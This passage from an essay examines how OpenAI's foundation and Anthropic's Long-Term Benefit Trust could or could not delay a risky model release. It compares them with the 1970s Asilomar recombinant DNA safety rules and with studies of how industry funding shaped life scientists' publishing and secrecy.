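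That offer made the staff's threat to leave believable. Suppose a researcher had $4 million of OpenAI equity. If most of her colleagues left, her shares might become nearly worthless even if she stayed, while Microsoft was offering to match her pay. She would therefore lose little by leaving with them. Nearly all the staff eventually signed the letter, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back after four days, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat.

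The board formally controlled OpenAI, but not most of what made the company valuable. The researchers could resign, and Microsoft owned the computers and had a licence to use OpenAI's models. To keep Altman out, the board would have had to accept that it might have little left to govern.

Investors' terms also shaped OpenAI's next restructuring. Investors in its October 2024 round could ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years, and a later round led by SoftBank could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion if it hadn't done so by the end of 2025. OpenAI first proposed a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control.

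In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to all returns above the caps and received 26% of the company. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune that nobody had ever thought this arrangement was the best one possible, but that it was the best OpenAI could do, given its start as a nonprofit and its need for funds (Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

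### What the foundation controls now

OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to both powers in a memorandum with California's attorney general. It also requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions, which is a stricter rule than public benefit corporation law sets.

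These powers are considerable, but most of the people who hold them also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, however, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but can't vote. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

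The foundation's 26% share of OpenAI would be worth $325 billion at November's valuation, although new share sales may have diluted it. If a delayed release cut OpenAI's valuation by 10%, the foundation would have about $32 billion less to spend on good causes. Its directors therefore face the same conflict as Anthropic's founders, who have pledged most of their shares to charity.

Because the foundation is a charity, public officials can go to court if it abandons its purpose. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued as a private citizen over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, but a jury ruled against him in May 2026.

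### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic could choose its structure from the start, since it was never a nonprofit. Its S-1 describes five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
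| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders effectively choose them. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve this control before the listing. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven founders can decide how their company votes. Selling more shares to the public doesn't reduce their 50.1%.

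Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders can't reach a majority, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. A deadlock would therefore leave the decision to ordinary shareholders. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. Together they have a claim on more than a quarter of the profits but no general voting rights. Their shares gain votes if sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

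The trust has five seats, and trustees must have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors. When Anthropic filed its S-1, the four serving trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them is an AI safety researcher by profession, which supports Mowshowitz's view that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

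The trust's majority on the board has been fragile. The trust gained the right to four seats in February 2026 and apparently filled the fourth in April, when Vas Narasimhan joined. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, noted that his seat was still empty in early October. For about five months, then, the board had three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

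### Who can overrule the trust

Most changes to the trust need the trustees' consent, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust or its powers without it, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the trust. The required supermajority grows over time, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections to the arrangement as it gained experience and more commitment to it as its models became more powerful. Neither the lawyers nor Anthropic gave the percentages in 2023.

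The IPO changed who can use this route. In June 2026, Fried described it as a kill switch for investors. By October, Mowshowitz read the S-1 to mean that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The founders' 50.1% also makes it hard for outsiders to act alone. If the rule counts general votes, all the other shareholders combined have only 49.9%, so they can't reach a supermajority without the founders.

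Outsiders would find it hard to overrule the trust or to enforce its purpose. That purpose matches Anthropic's, and under the 2023 terms only the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can go to court if the trustees ignore it. Anthropic's trustees therefore answer mostly to one another and to the people they are meant to check, whereas OpenAI's foundation is answerable to two state attorneys general.

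### A six-month delay at OpenAI

Suppose safety staff want to delay a finished model's release by six months because it helps too readily with cyberattacks, and the company expects the model to earn $10 billion in that time.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group would assess the risk and make a recommendation, but Altman or someone he designates would decide. If he accepted the delay, investors could do little about it in court. Because OpenAI isn't listed, they would need to own 2% of the company to sue under PBC law, and under the memorandum, directors must ignore profits on safety questions. Investors have more power over the next funding round, since OpenAI still needs their money and they could offer less or none.

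If Altman chose to release the model, the staff's best hope would be the foundation's safety committee. It could order a halt without dismissing anyone, a power much easier to use than the board's power to dismiss Altman, which it tried to use in 2023. If Altman defied the committee, the foundation could replace the company's directors with people willing to remove him, and the attorneys general could try to enforce the memorandum. Staff who expected the delay to reduce the value of their shares could threaten to leave, as they did before.

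### A six-month delay at Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus is less clear about who would make the decision. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studies AI, told Stokel-Walker he hadn't seen any explicit rule that such a question must go to the board. Executives would presumably decide first, and the board could step in because it oversees them.

If Dario Amodei wanted to release the model and the staff persuaded all four of the trust's directors that he was wrong, those four could outvote the other three. If one of the four sided with Amodei, the release would go ahead. This assumes that the trust's four seats are full and that a simple majority is enough. Gioino reports that some board decisions need more than a simple majority.

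The trustees couldn't order a delay themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the S-1, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could replace a director who voted for release, but that could take longer than launching the model. They also have a right to ask the company for information, but under the 2023 terms it can withhold confidential customer data and anything that would take clearly unreasonable effort to provide.

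Public shareholders couldn't vote Amodei out if he wanted the delay, because they can't outvote the founders and don't choose the trust's directors. But they could sell their shares, and the fall in price could turn some staff against the delay. If the delay made Anthropic miss its revenue targets, Google could also defer some of the $10 billion in financing it still offers. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used its contracts to pressure Anthropic.

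At both companies, a cautious chief executive can resist investors fairly easily, but cautious staff would find it much harder to stop a chief executive who wants to go ahead. They would have to convince board members who meet only occasionally, know less about the model than its developers do and would be overruling the person who runs the company. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. After a missed target, even a cautious chief executive might change their mind, and then only the board could insist on the delay.

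### Does formal power protect a mission?

The main evidence against these structures is what happened at OpenAI in 2023. The directors had all the legal power they needed to fire Sam Altman, but within a week they gave in to pressure from staff who held equity and an investor who offered those staff jobs. Fried argues that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, the directors most concerned about safety left the board, and some leading safety researchers later left the company.

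The board may instead have lost because it explained itself badly. Staff heard that Altman had been less than candid, but not what he had concealed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, gave details only six months later, when she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she had told the staff that weekend, perhaps half of them would have supported the board, and Microsoft could have hired only the other half. This is plausible but hard to test. Staff might have thought the missing details trivial compared with their shares, or trusted Altman more than the board.

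An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had caused the dismissal. The board wasn't trying to stop any particular model either, so the dismissal wasn't a clear contest between safety and profit. Staff who would fight for a popular chief executive might accept a delayed product, especially if their own colleagues had asked for the delay. The episode shows that a board may be unable to dismiss a chief executive whom the staff want to keep, but it is weaker evidence about whether a safety committee could hold back a release.

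Later structures differ from the one that failed, but they don't stop staff from quitting. Hiring all of a lab's employees would cost more now, but a rival could still afford it. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees had $4 million of unvested shares, a rival could replace all those shares for about $21 billion, less than half of what Amazon invested in OpenAI. The rival would also need enough spare chips to attract the employees, which may be harder.

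At Anthropic, staff might not need to threaten to leave to reverse the founders' dismissal. On Mowshowitz's reading, if the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and the other founders and most employees objected, they could overrule the trust by voting. OpenAI's staff had to bring their company close to collapse to reverse a dismissal. A vote would be much less destructive, but the power to overrule the trust also means the trust can't protect the mission from a mistake that the founders and employees make together.

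Fried thinks the best feature of Anthropic's design is that its trustees can be overruled, because trustees who know they can lose their power will use it moderately. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), he and Idan Reiter worry about self-appointed people who can override investors and lose little by doing so. Their example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let independent directors protect the brand's social mission, and in 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner.

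Boycotts and lawsuits followed. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and the company's market value fell by $20 billion or more over the following months. Some of that fall probably had other causes, including Unilever's unpopular attempt to buy a healthcare business. In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors had intended.

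Critics who care more about safety than about investors dislike Anthropic's override for the same reason Fried likes it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic has never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders oppose. Both sides may be right about how trustees will behave. If trustees expect to lose any fight over large sums of money, they will insist on cheap precautions and give way on expensive ones, much as managers at these labs have given staff cheap concessions but few expensive ones.

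Since the IPO, Anthropic's trustees have had to worry more about the founders and employees than about outside investors. This should help if those insiders care more about safety than outside investors do, as many of them probably do. But it relies on the insiders' judgement, and the founders also have the most invested in Anthropic's success, in reputation as well as money.

Google DeepMind offers a rough comparison because it has no such structure. Its founders negotiated with Google for years for more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have all adopted clauses that tie some of their safeguards to what rivals do, and Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause. This suggests that mission structures do not make a large difference, since otherwise OpenAI and Anthropic should have kept their safety promises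 better than DeepMind did. OpenAI and Anthropic have made some decisions that favoured caution at the expense of their business, such as cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra and refusing the Pentagon's terms, but there is no public evidence that the foundation or the trust forced either decision on an unwilling chief executive.

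## Recombinant DNA, where safety rules and companies grew up together

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to restrain themselves when they had to raise billions from investors. Biologists in the 1970s, by contrast, wrote safety rules for the new technology of recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining genetic material from different sources, before almost anyone had invested in it. Scientists agreed on the main rules in February 1975, and Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, followed in April 1976. But some of the scientists who helped write the rules were already applying for a patent at the time, so historians disagree about how far safety came first.

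### Early experiments and the first pause

Much of the early work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that is easy to grow in a laboratory and also lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the controversy to Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University. Berg was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli* so that the bacteria would copy it.

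In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg and warned him that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg saw little danger at first, but he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe. By that winter he had postponed the experiment.

Berg then organised a meeting on the hazards of cancer viruses, which about 100 scientists attended in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Some of them worried that safety measures would hold back research. Francis Black of Yale said that even if five or ten people died, the lives that cancer research would save might justify it. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no part in the work or in the fame it brought. The exchange appears in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson,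 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Biologists evidently had strong reasons to take risks before there was any profit in the field.

Caution also put Mertz at a disadvantage. In 1972 she discovered that an enzyme called EcoRI cut DNA so that the ends stuck together easily, which made it much easier to join DNA from different species. She made such molecules but destroyed them without putting them into bacteria. Stanley Cohen, a geneticist who worked down the hall from Berg's laboratory, and Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), then used the method on bacterial DNA, and in March 1973 they got E. coli to copy the result. Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors, though Mertz might have been first.

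By October 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into E. coli. The bacteria copied the DNA and transcribed it into RNA, an early step in making a protein. This suggested that bacteria might one day manufacture human proteins, such as insulin for people with diabetes.

### A moratorium and a patent application

Cohen had wanted to keep the first results quiet until publication, but Boyer described them at a conference in June 1973. Some of the scientists who heard him were alarmed, and the participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. Berg led it, and its letter appeared in *Science* on July 26, 1974. In that letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

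- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they didn't already have it
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) or to the DNA of other viruses

The letter asked scientists only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, so an experiment like Morrow's could still go ahead. Its eleven signers, who included Cohen and Boyer, acknowledged that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

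A month before the letter appeared, Cohen had given Stanford's licensing office a description of the invention. Niels Reimers of that office had read a *New York Times* article in May about bacteria that might make insulin. Berg told Reimers he had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated too, until Reimers argued that universities shouldn't leave all the profits from their discoveries to private companies. US law gave inventors one year after publication to apply for a patent. The first paper had come out in November 1973, so Stanford filed in November 1974, during the moratorium both inventors had signed on to.

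Stanford's lawyer asked Cohen and Boyer's co-authors to confirm in writing that they were not co-inventors. Two of them, Morrow and Robert Helling, refused. Morrow asked how Cohen and Boyer could patent methods that NIH had mostly paid for, and he insisted the patent must not restrict other scientists. Helling thought an honest list of inventors would include at least himself, Morrow, Mertz and her co-author Ronald Davis. Merton's norm of communalism was at stake, because Morrow and Helling feared the patent would restrict use of the discovery and credit the wrong people.

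In early February 1975, Stanford officials and biochemists discussed whether to drop the patent application, give it to an outside body or go ahead with it. They worried about how it would look to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". Yi cites the historian Matthew Cobb, who argues that Berg feared publicity about the patent would derail the coming safety talks. Most scientists in the field didn't yet know about the application. When Helling asked Cohen about the patent at the second Asilomar meeting, Cohen refused to discuss it.

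Cohen said he wouldn't profit personally and that the money should go to the university. In 1976 he also defended the patent as a safety measure, because Stanford could require companies to follow federal rules in return for a licence. But Reimers had privately conceded that the main protection against misuse was scientists' own responsible conduct. Stanford also had no licence to withhold during the years when scientists were most worried, because the Patent Office didn't issue the patent until December 1980.

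### How the second Asilomar meeting matched precautions to risk

About 90 American scientists and 60 from other countries met at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975, to decide whether the moratorium should end. They concluded that most work could resume if the precautions were strict enough for the estimated danger. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment and a group of experiments that nobody should yet attempt:

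| Level of risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
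| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Deferred | Copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins | None adequate yet |

Weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Air locks and cabinets fail if someone makes a mistake, but a strain that can hardly live outside the laboratory is fairly safe even if it escapes. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, promoted the idea at the meeting, and a group of scientists stayed up late designing a safer virus for carrying genes into bacteria.

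NIH later set a standard that only about one bacterium in 100 million of such strains should survive outside the laboratory. A dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so about ten would survive a one-millilitre spill, about 100,000 would survive a ten-litre spill, and about 100 million would survive if a 10,000-litre factory tank spilled. Survivors wouldn't necessarily harm anyone, but the calculation helps explain why the scientists deferred any experiment with more than ten litres of culture if the bacteria could make something harmful.

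On the last morning, the participants approved the organisers' statement by a show of hands. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist. Cohen complained that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its final wording. Watson had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, but now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions.

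### Why scientists complied

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium. They complied largely because it lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments, which left most of them with other work to do. Reputation also mattered, because the field was small and its most respected members had asked everyone to stop. Anyone who published a forbidden experiment would have had to explain it to the people who reviewed their papers and grant applications.

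Reputation alone had not always been enough. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, hesitated to share some hybrid viruses he thought might be hazardous. Watson, whose laboratory wanted them, told him of several ways he could be forced to hand them over. NIH later let Lewis require recipients to sign a promise to take precautions, but according to Fredrickson, a number of them broke it.

The rules of 1975 and 1976 were easier to enforce because NIH funded the great majority of recombinant DNA research and could withdraw its support. A professor who ignored the rules to gain two months on her rivals risked losing the grant that paid for her whole laboratory.

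Fear of outside control also helped the participants agree. On the evening before the vote at Asilomar, a law professor described how scientists might be sued if someone fell ill, and suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up setting the rules for their experiments. Fredrickson writes that the lawyers' talks made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The same fear led Lederberg to the opposite conclusion, because he worried that detailed recommendations would become legislation. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, finds that by 1973 scientists in the field had broadly accepted that they could not keep the public's confidence without some government regulation.

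A sense of duty is harder to separate from these motives, but it clearly influenced some people. Mertz gave up a likely scientific first before there were any rules, and Berg postponed his own experiment when nobody could have punished him for continuing. For most of their colleagues, duty and self-interest both favored following the rules, so their compliance doesn't show how they would have behaved if it had required a large sacrifice.

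### Rules for grant holders and requests to companies

NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. On June 23, 1976, it announced full guidelines for its own laboratories and for the scientists and contractors it funded (NIH, 1976). NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* describes them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced.

NIH hoped that everyone else would adopt the guidelines too, but it had no power over companies that took none of its money. In March 1977 a federal committee recommended a law to cover private research, and protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum carried a sign demanding "public debate before private profit". Many scientists, including Cohen, opposed legislation. Congress considered several bills but passed none, so companies continued to comply voluntarily.

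Companies did have reasons to comply. An accident could have brought lawsuits and the legislation they wanted to avoid, and a firm that hoped to sell a drug would eventually need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Companies had also joined the discussions early. Fredrickson's list of participants at the 1975 meeting includes six people from companies or company-run institutes, including Merck and General Electric. But a company could drop a voluntary rule that became too expensive, and outsiders might never have found out.

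Some cities filled the gap with their own rules. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, applied the NIH guidelines, with additions, to every laboratory in the city, including private ones. The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms, and Scheffler (2025) argues that the local rules made commercial biotechnology possible there. The argument is plausible, because clear rules reduce the risk that angry neighbours will close a building on which a company is about to spend millions. The area's universities would probably have attracted companies anyway, so the rules may have helped without being the main cause.

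### The race to make insulin

Boyer had considered making human insulin in bacteria as early as 1974. He founded Genentech with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, about two months before NIH issued its guidelines. The investment firm Kleiner Perkins put in $100,000, which paid for work on insulin in Boyer's university laboratory. Two academic groups, led by Howard Goodman at UCSF and Walter Gilbert at Harvard, were also trying to produce insulin.

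The guidelines required anyone putting natural human DNA into bacteria to use a laboratory with the highest level of containment, because the DNA might carry hidden viruses. Very few such laboratories existed, so the rule was a serious obstacle. Gilbert's group eventually took its work to one in Britain, but managed to clone only rat genes there.

Genentech avoided the problem by building the gene from chemicals. Human insulin has 51 amino acids, each specified by three letters of DNA, so 153 letters are enough to encode it. Chemists who assemble those letters themselves know what the DNA contains and can be sure it doesn't include a virus. In February 1977 Boyer arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, of the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to make an artificial gene. They tested the method on somatostatin, a hormone with only 14 amino acids, and announced their success that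 December. In 1978 they and Genentech used bacteria to produce human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract to develop it.

Riggs later recalled that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan". Yi argues that Genentech might not have won the race without the Asilomar rules. That is plausible, but the artificial gene had another advantage. Natural animal genes contain stretches called introns, which bacteria can't remove, so a natural gene might not have worked anyway.

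Goodman's group stayed with natural genes, starting with rat insulin. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in the group, began using the plasmid pBR322, which NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. Ullrich thought approval was enough. The group discovered the mistake on February 4 but kept studying the bacteria for about another month before destroying them. When the group published a successful experiment with a different plasmid, some people suspected that the experiment hadn't happened as described, because NIH had certified that plasmid only three weeks before the experiment was finished.

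An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory during this period wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The first breach may have been an honest mistake, but the researchers were much less innocent when they discovered it and carried on. Commercial pressure only partly explains their conduct. Ullrich worked in a university laboratory, and whoever cloned the gene first would have become famous even without a patent. The prospect of a patent also gave researchers a reason to obey the rules, because the alleged violations cast doubt on whether UCSF could patent its insulin work.

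The race also damaged relationships. Boyer and Goodman had worked together closely, but Genentech made them competitors. Another UCSF scientist, David Martin, complained of "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab". The plasmids at UCSF probably endangered nobody, but scientists who had shared enzymes and ideas in 1973 now had reasons to withhold them.

### The money arrives in 1980

In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four, in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, that an inventor could patent a living, human-made microorganism. Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric, who had attended Asilomar in 1975, had combined natural plasmids to create a bacterium that could break down crude oil. He had not used the Cohen-Boyer method, but the ruling meant that companies using it could hope to patent the organisms they made. Since 1975 the Patent Office had been willing to allow most of Stanford's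 claims to the process of making recombinant DNA, but not its claims to the products.

Genentech sold shares to the public for the first time on October 14. It had no product on the market until US regulators approved its insulin two years later. The shares went on sale at $35, rose to $88 within an hour and closed at about $71. At that price Boyer's stake was worth roughly $66 million. Biologists who had expected only a salary and perhaps a prize from research now had a colleague who had become extremely rich from it.

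That autumn Harvard considered helping to found a company based on the research of one of its molecular biologists, Mark Ptashne, in return for a minority share. Professors objected that this would change how the university treated them. If two biologists wanted the same laboratory and the work of one could double the value of Harvard's shares, the other would have good reason to doubt that the university had chosen fairly, even if it had. Harvard's president, Derek Bok, abandoned the plan in November. Ptashne helped start the company, Genetics Institute, without Harvard as a part-owner, so the decision protected the university, but not Ptashne, from a conflict of interest.

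In December Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which let universities own inventions they had made with federal money and required them to share the royalties with the inventors. This settled Morrow's question about publicly funded work in favour of patents and made patenting such work routine. Stanford had been able to apply for a patent earlier only because it had a special agreement with the government, and NIH had spent much of 1976 asking people whether such agreements should cover recombinant DNA.

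The Cohen-Boyer patents restricted science less than Morrow had feared. Stanford let university researchers use the method without a licence and sold licences to any company that wanted one. The patents brought in about $255 million before they expired in 1997. But that income gave other universities a reason to seek patents on work that their scientists would once simply have published.

### Looser rules and standards for factories

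By the time Genentech went public, NIH had relaxed much of its policy. The first substantial changes came at the end of 1978. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with E. coli K-12, a weakened laboratory strain, and many scientists who worked with it no longer had to notify NIH. About 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used this strain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

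New evidence supported these changes. Scientists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. The discovery of introns removed another worry, because it meant that bacteria usually couldn't make working proteins from natural animal genes. Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that none of the feared hazards had appeared in the 15 or so years since the meeting. Strict precautions might explain the safe record at first, but probably not its continuing for a decade after the rules were loosened.

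Yi, drawing on the historian Susan Wright, also attributes the changes partly to pressure for deregulation and private ownership. The timing fits, since American laboratories and companies were racing to clone valuable genes. But on December 29, 1978, the NIH advisory committee also gained 14 new members, including six who were not biologists. The NIH would have had little reason to bring in more outsiders if it only wanted to please industry. Commercial pressure may well have sped up the changes, but the evidence of safety was strong enough to justify most of them.

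Industrial-scale production needed separate rules. The Asilomar organisers had warned that large-scale use in industry might cause serious problems in the longer term, and said scientists should first learn much more about how the bacteria behaved. NIH did not publish containment recommendations for large-scale work until 1980, about four years after Genentech's founding. Later versions applied to more than ten litres of culture and set several levels of precaution. The lowest level was for organisms with a good safety record, and the higher ones required closed tanks and treatment of waste.

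These standards were also voluntary for a company without NIH money, and the NIH (1994) guidelines still had a section on voluntary compliance. By then other agencies could control much of what companies did, since the Food and Drug Administration could inspect a drug's factory or refuse to approve the drug. But the agencies coordinated poorly. The government set up a committee of five of them in 1986, and by 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend until the others agreed to reform the committee.

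### Did safety come before money?

In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) calls the usual account of Asilomar "near-mythic". In that account, scientists saw a danger, governed themselves and kept the public's trust while the technology succeeded. The dates partly support this account. Berg postponed his experiment in 1971, five years before Genentech was founded, and the Asilomar statement could still describe the technique as having no practical application.

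Yi argues that recombinant DNA research raised commercial hopes from the beginning. In 1969 Peter Lobban, another Stanford student, proposed using bacteria to make human hormones. The *New York Times* wrote about bacterial insulin two months before the call for a moratorium. Two signers of that call were also the inventors on Stanford's patent application. By the time scientists met in 1975 to discuss safety, a few were already arguing about ownership.

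Both accounts can be right, because the main safety rules came after commercial ambition but before large financial stakes. In February 1975 a scientist might have imagined an insulin company, but she didn't own shares in one, and no investor would have demanded an explanation if she had supported a longer pause. By October 1980 a six-month halt could have cut Boyer's fortune by millions of dollars.

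There is little sign that the patent weakened the rules. Cohen voted against the Asilomar statement, but so did Watson and Lederberg, who were not inventors on the patent, and almost everyone else voted for it. NIH then made the rules stricter while the patent application was still pending. The patent's clearest effect on the safety debate was secrecy, since most participants at Asilomar did not know about an interest they might have wanted to discuss.

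The organisers had deliberately kept the agenda narrow. David Baltimore, one of them, opened the meeting by excluding human genetic engineering and weapons from the discussion so that participants could concentrate on accidents. The organisers didn't invite Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss who would control the research. The participants agreed to give safer bacteria and plasmids freely to any researcher who wanted them, but they made no rules about patents, company shares or secrecy. One participant later complained that Asilomar had done "little or nothing" about what big business would do to universities.

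## What industry money did to life scientists' conduct

Biotechnology companies multiplied after 1980, and researchers have since studied how industry money affects university biologists. Most of this work compares scientists who had industry ties with scientists who didn't, so it can't show whether the ties changed their conduct. A few studies get closer to showing cause and effect by following the same discoveries or drugs under different owners and funders.

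### More papers and more trade secrets

*University-industry research relationships in biotechnology* (Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues, 1986) surveyed more than 1,200 faculty members at 40 major American universities. Biotechnology researchers with industry funding published, patented and earned more than colleagues without it, and did more administrative work. They were also much more likely to say that their research had led to trade secrets and that commercial considerations had influenced their choice of projects.

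Companies had good reason to pay for university work. *Industrial support of university research in biotechnology* (1986) found that the university research they funded produced more patent applications per dollar than their other research.

A second survey, in 1994 and 1995, covered 2,052 life scientists at 50 universities, and 28% of them had industry funding. Some of the people who ran it summarise the results in Issues in Science and Technology's *Managing the Triple Helix in the Life Sciences*, and the original paper adds the figures on secrecy and choice of topic:

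| | With industry funding | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published in three years | 14.6 | 10.1 |
| Had a product on the market | 26.1% | 10.8% |
| Had a start-up company | 14.3% | 6.0% |
| Said their work had led to trade secrets | 14.5% | 4.7% |
| Considered commercial value when choosing topics | 35% | 14% |

The money may explain the higher output, since it pays for equipment and assistants. But companies also look for productive scientists to fund, and those scientists would have published more anyway, so the survey can't show whether the money raised output.

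The amount of money seems to matter too. Scientists with corporate funding published more only "up to a point", according to The Scientist's *Studies Call Attention To Ethics Of Industry Support*. Those who got more than two-thirds of their research money from industry published less than those with moderate support. Heavy dependence may leave scientists doing work that a company wants to keep private, or scientists who can't win public grants may turn to companies instead.

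### Who withheld results, and why

Blumenthal (1997) surveyed 2,167 life scientists about secrecy. About 20% had delayed publishing a result by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, for reasons that included patents and protecting a lead over rivals. Krimsky (2018) notes that 9% had refused to share results or materials with other university scientists. Scientists with industry funding or commercial projects of their own were more likely to have delayed publication. Blumenthal nevertheless concluded that withholding was not widespread.

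The most worrying reason scientists gave for delaying publication was to slow the spread of undesired results. Of the 410 who had delayed publication, 28% gave this reason, or about 115 people, one in twenty of everyone surveyed. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* notes that the question was meant to cover both pressure from sponsors and self-censorship by scientists. Sponsors did apply pressure at times. Boots Pharmaceutical, for example, tried to stop researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, from publishing a finding that generic versions of its thyroid drug Synthroid worked just as well. The paper appeared in 1997, two years late.

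Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists in 2000 about refusals to share. Of the geneticists who had asked other academics for data or materials behind a published paper, 47% had been refused at least once in three years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002). Refusals were less common than this suggests, because colleagues turned down only about 10% of requests. At that rate, someone who made six requests would have a 47% chance of at least one refusal. Still, 28% of geneticists said that refusals had prevented them from confirming published research.

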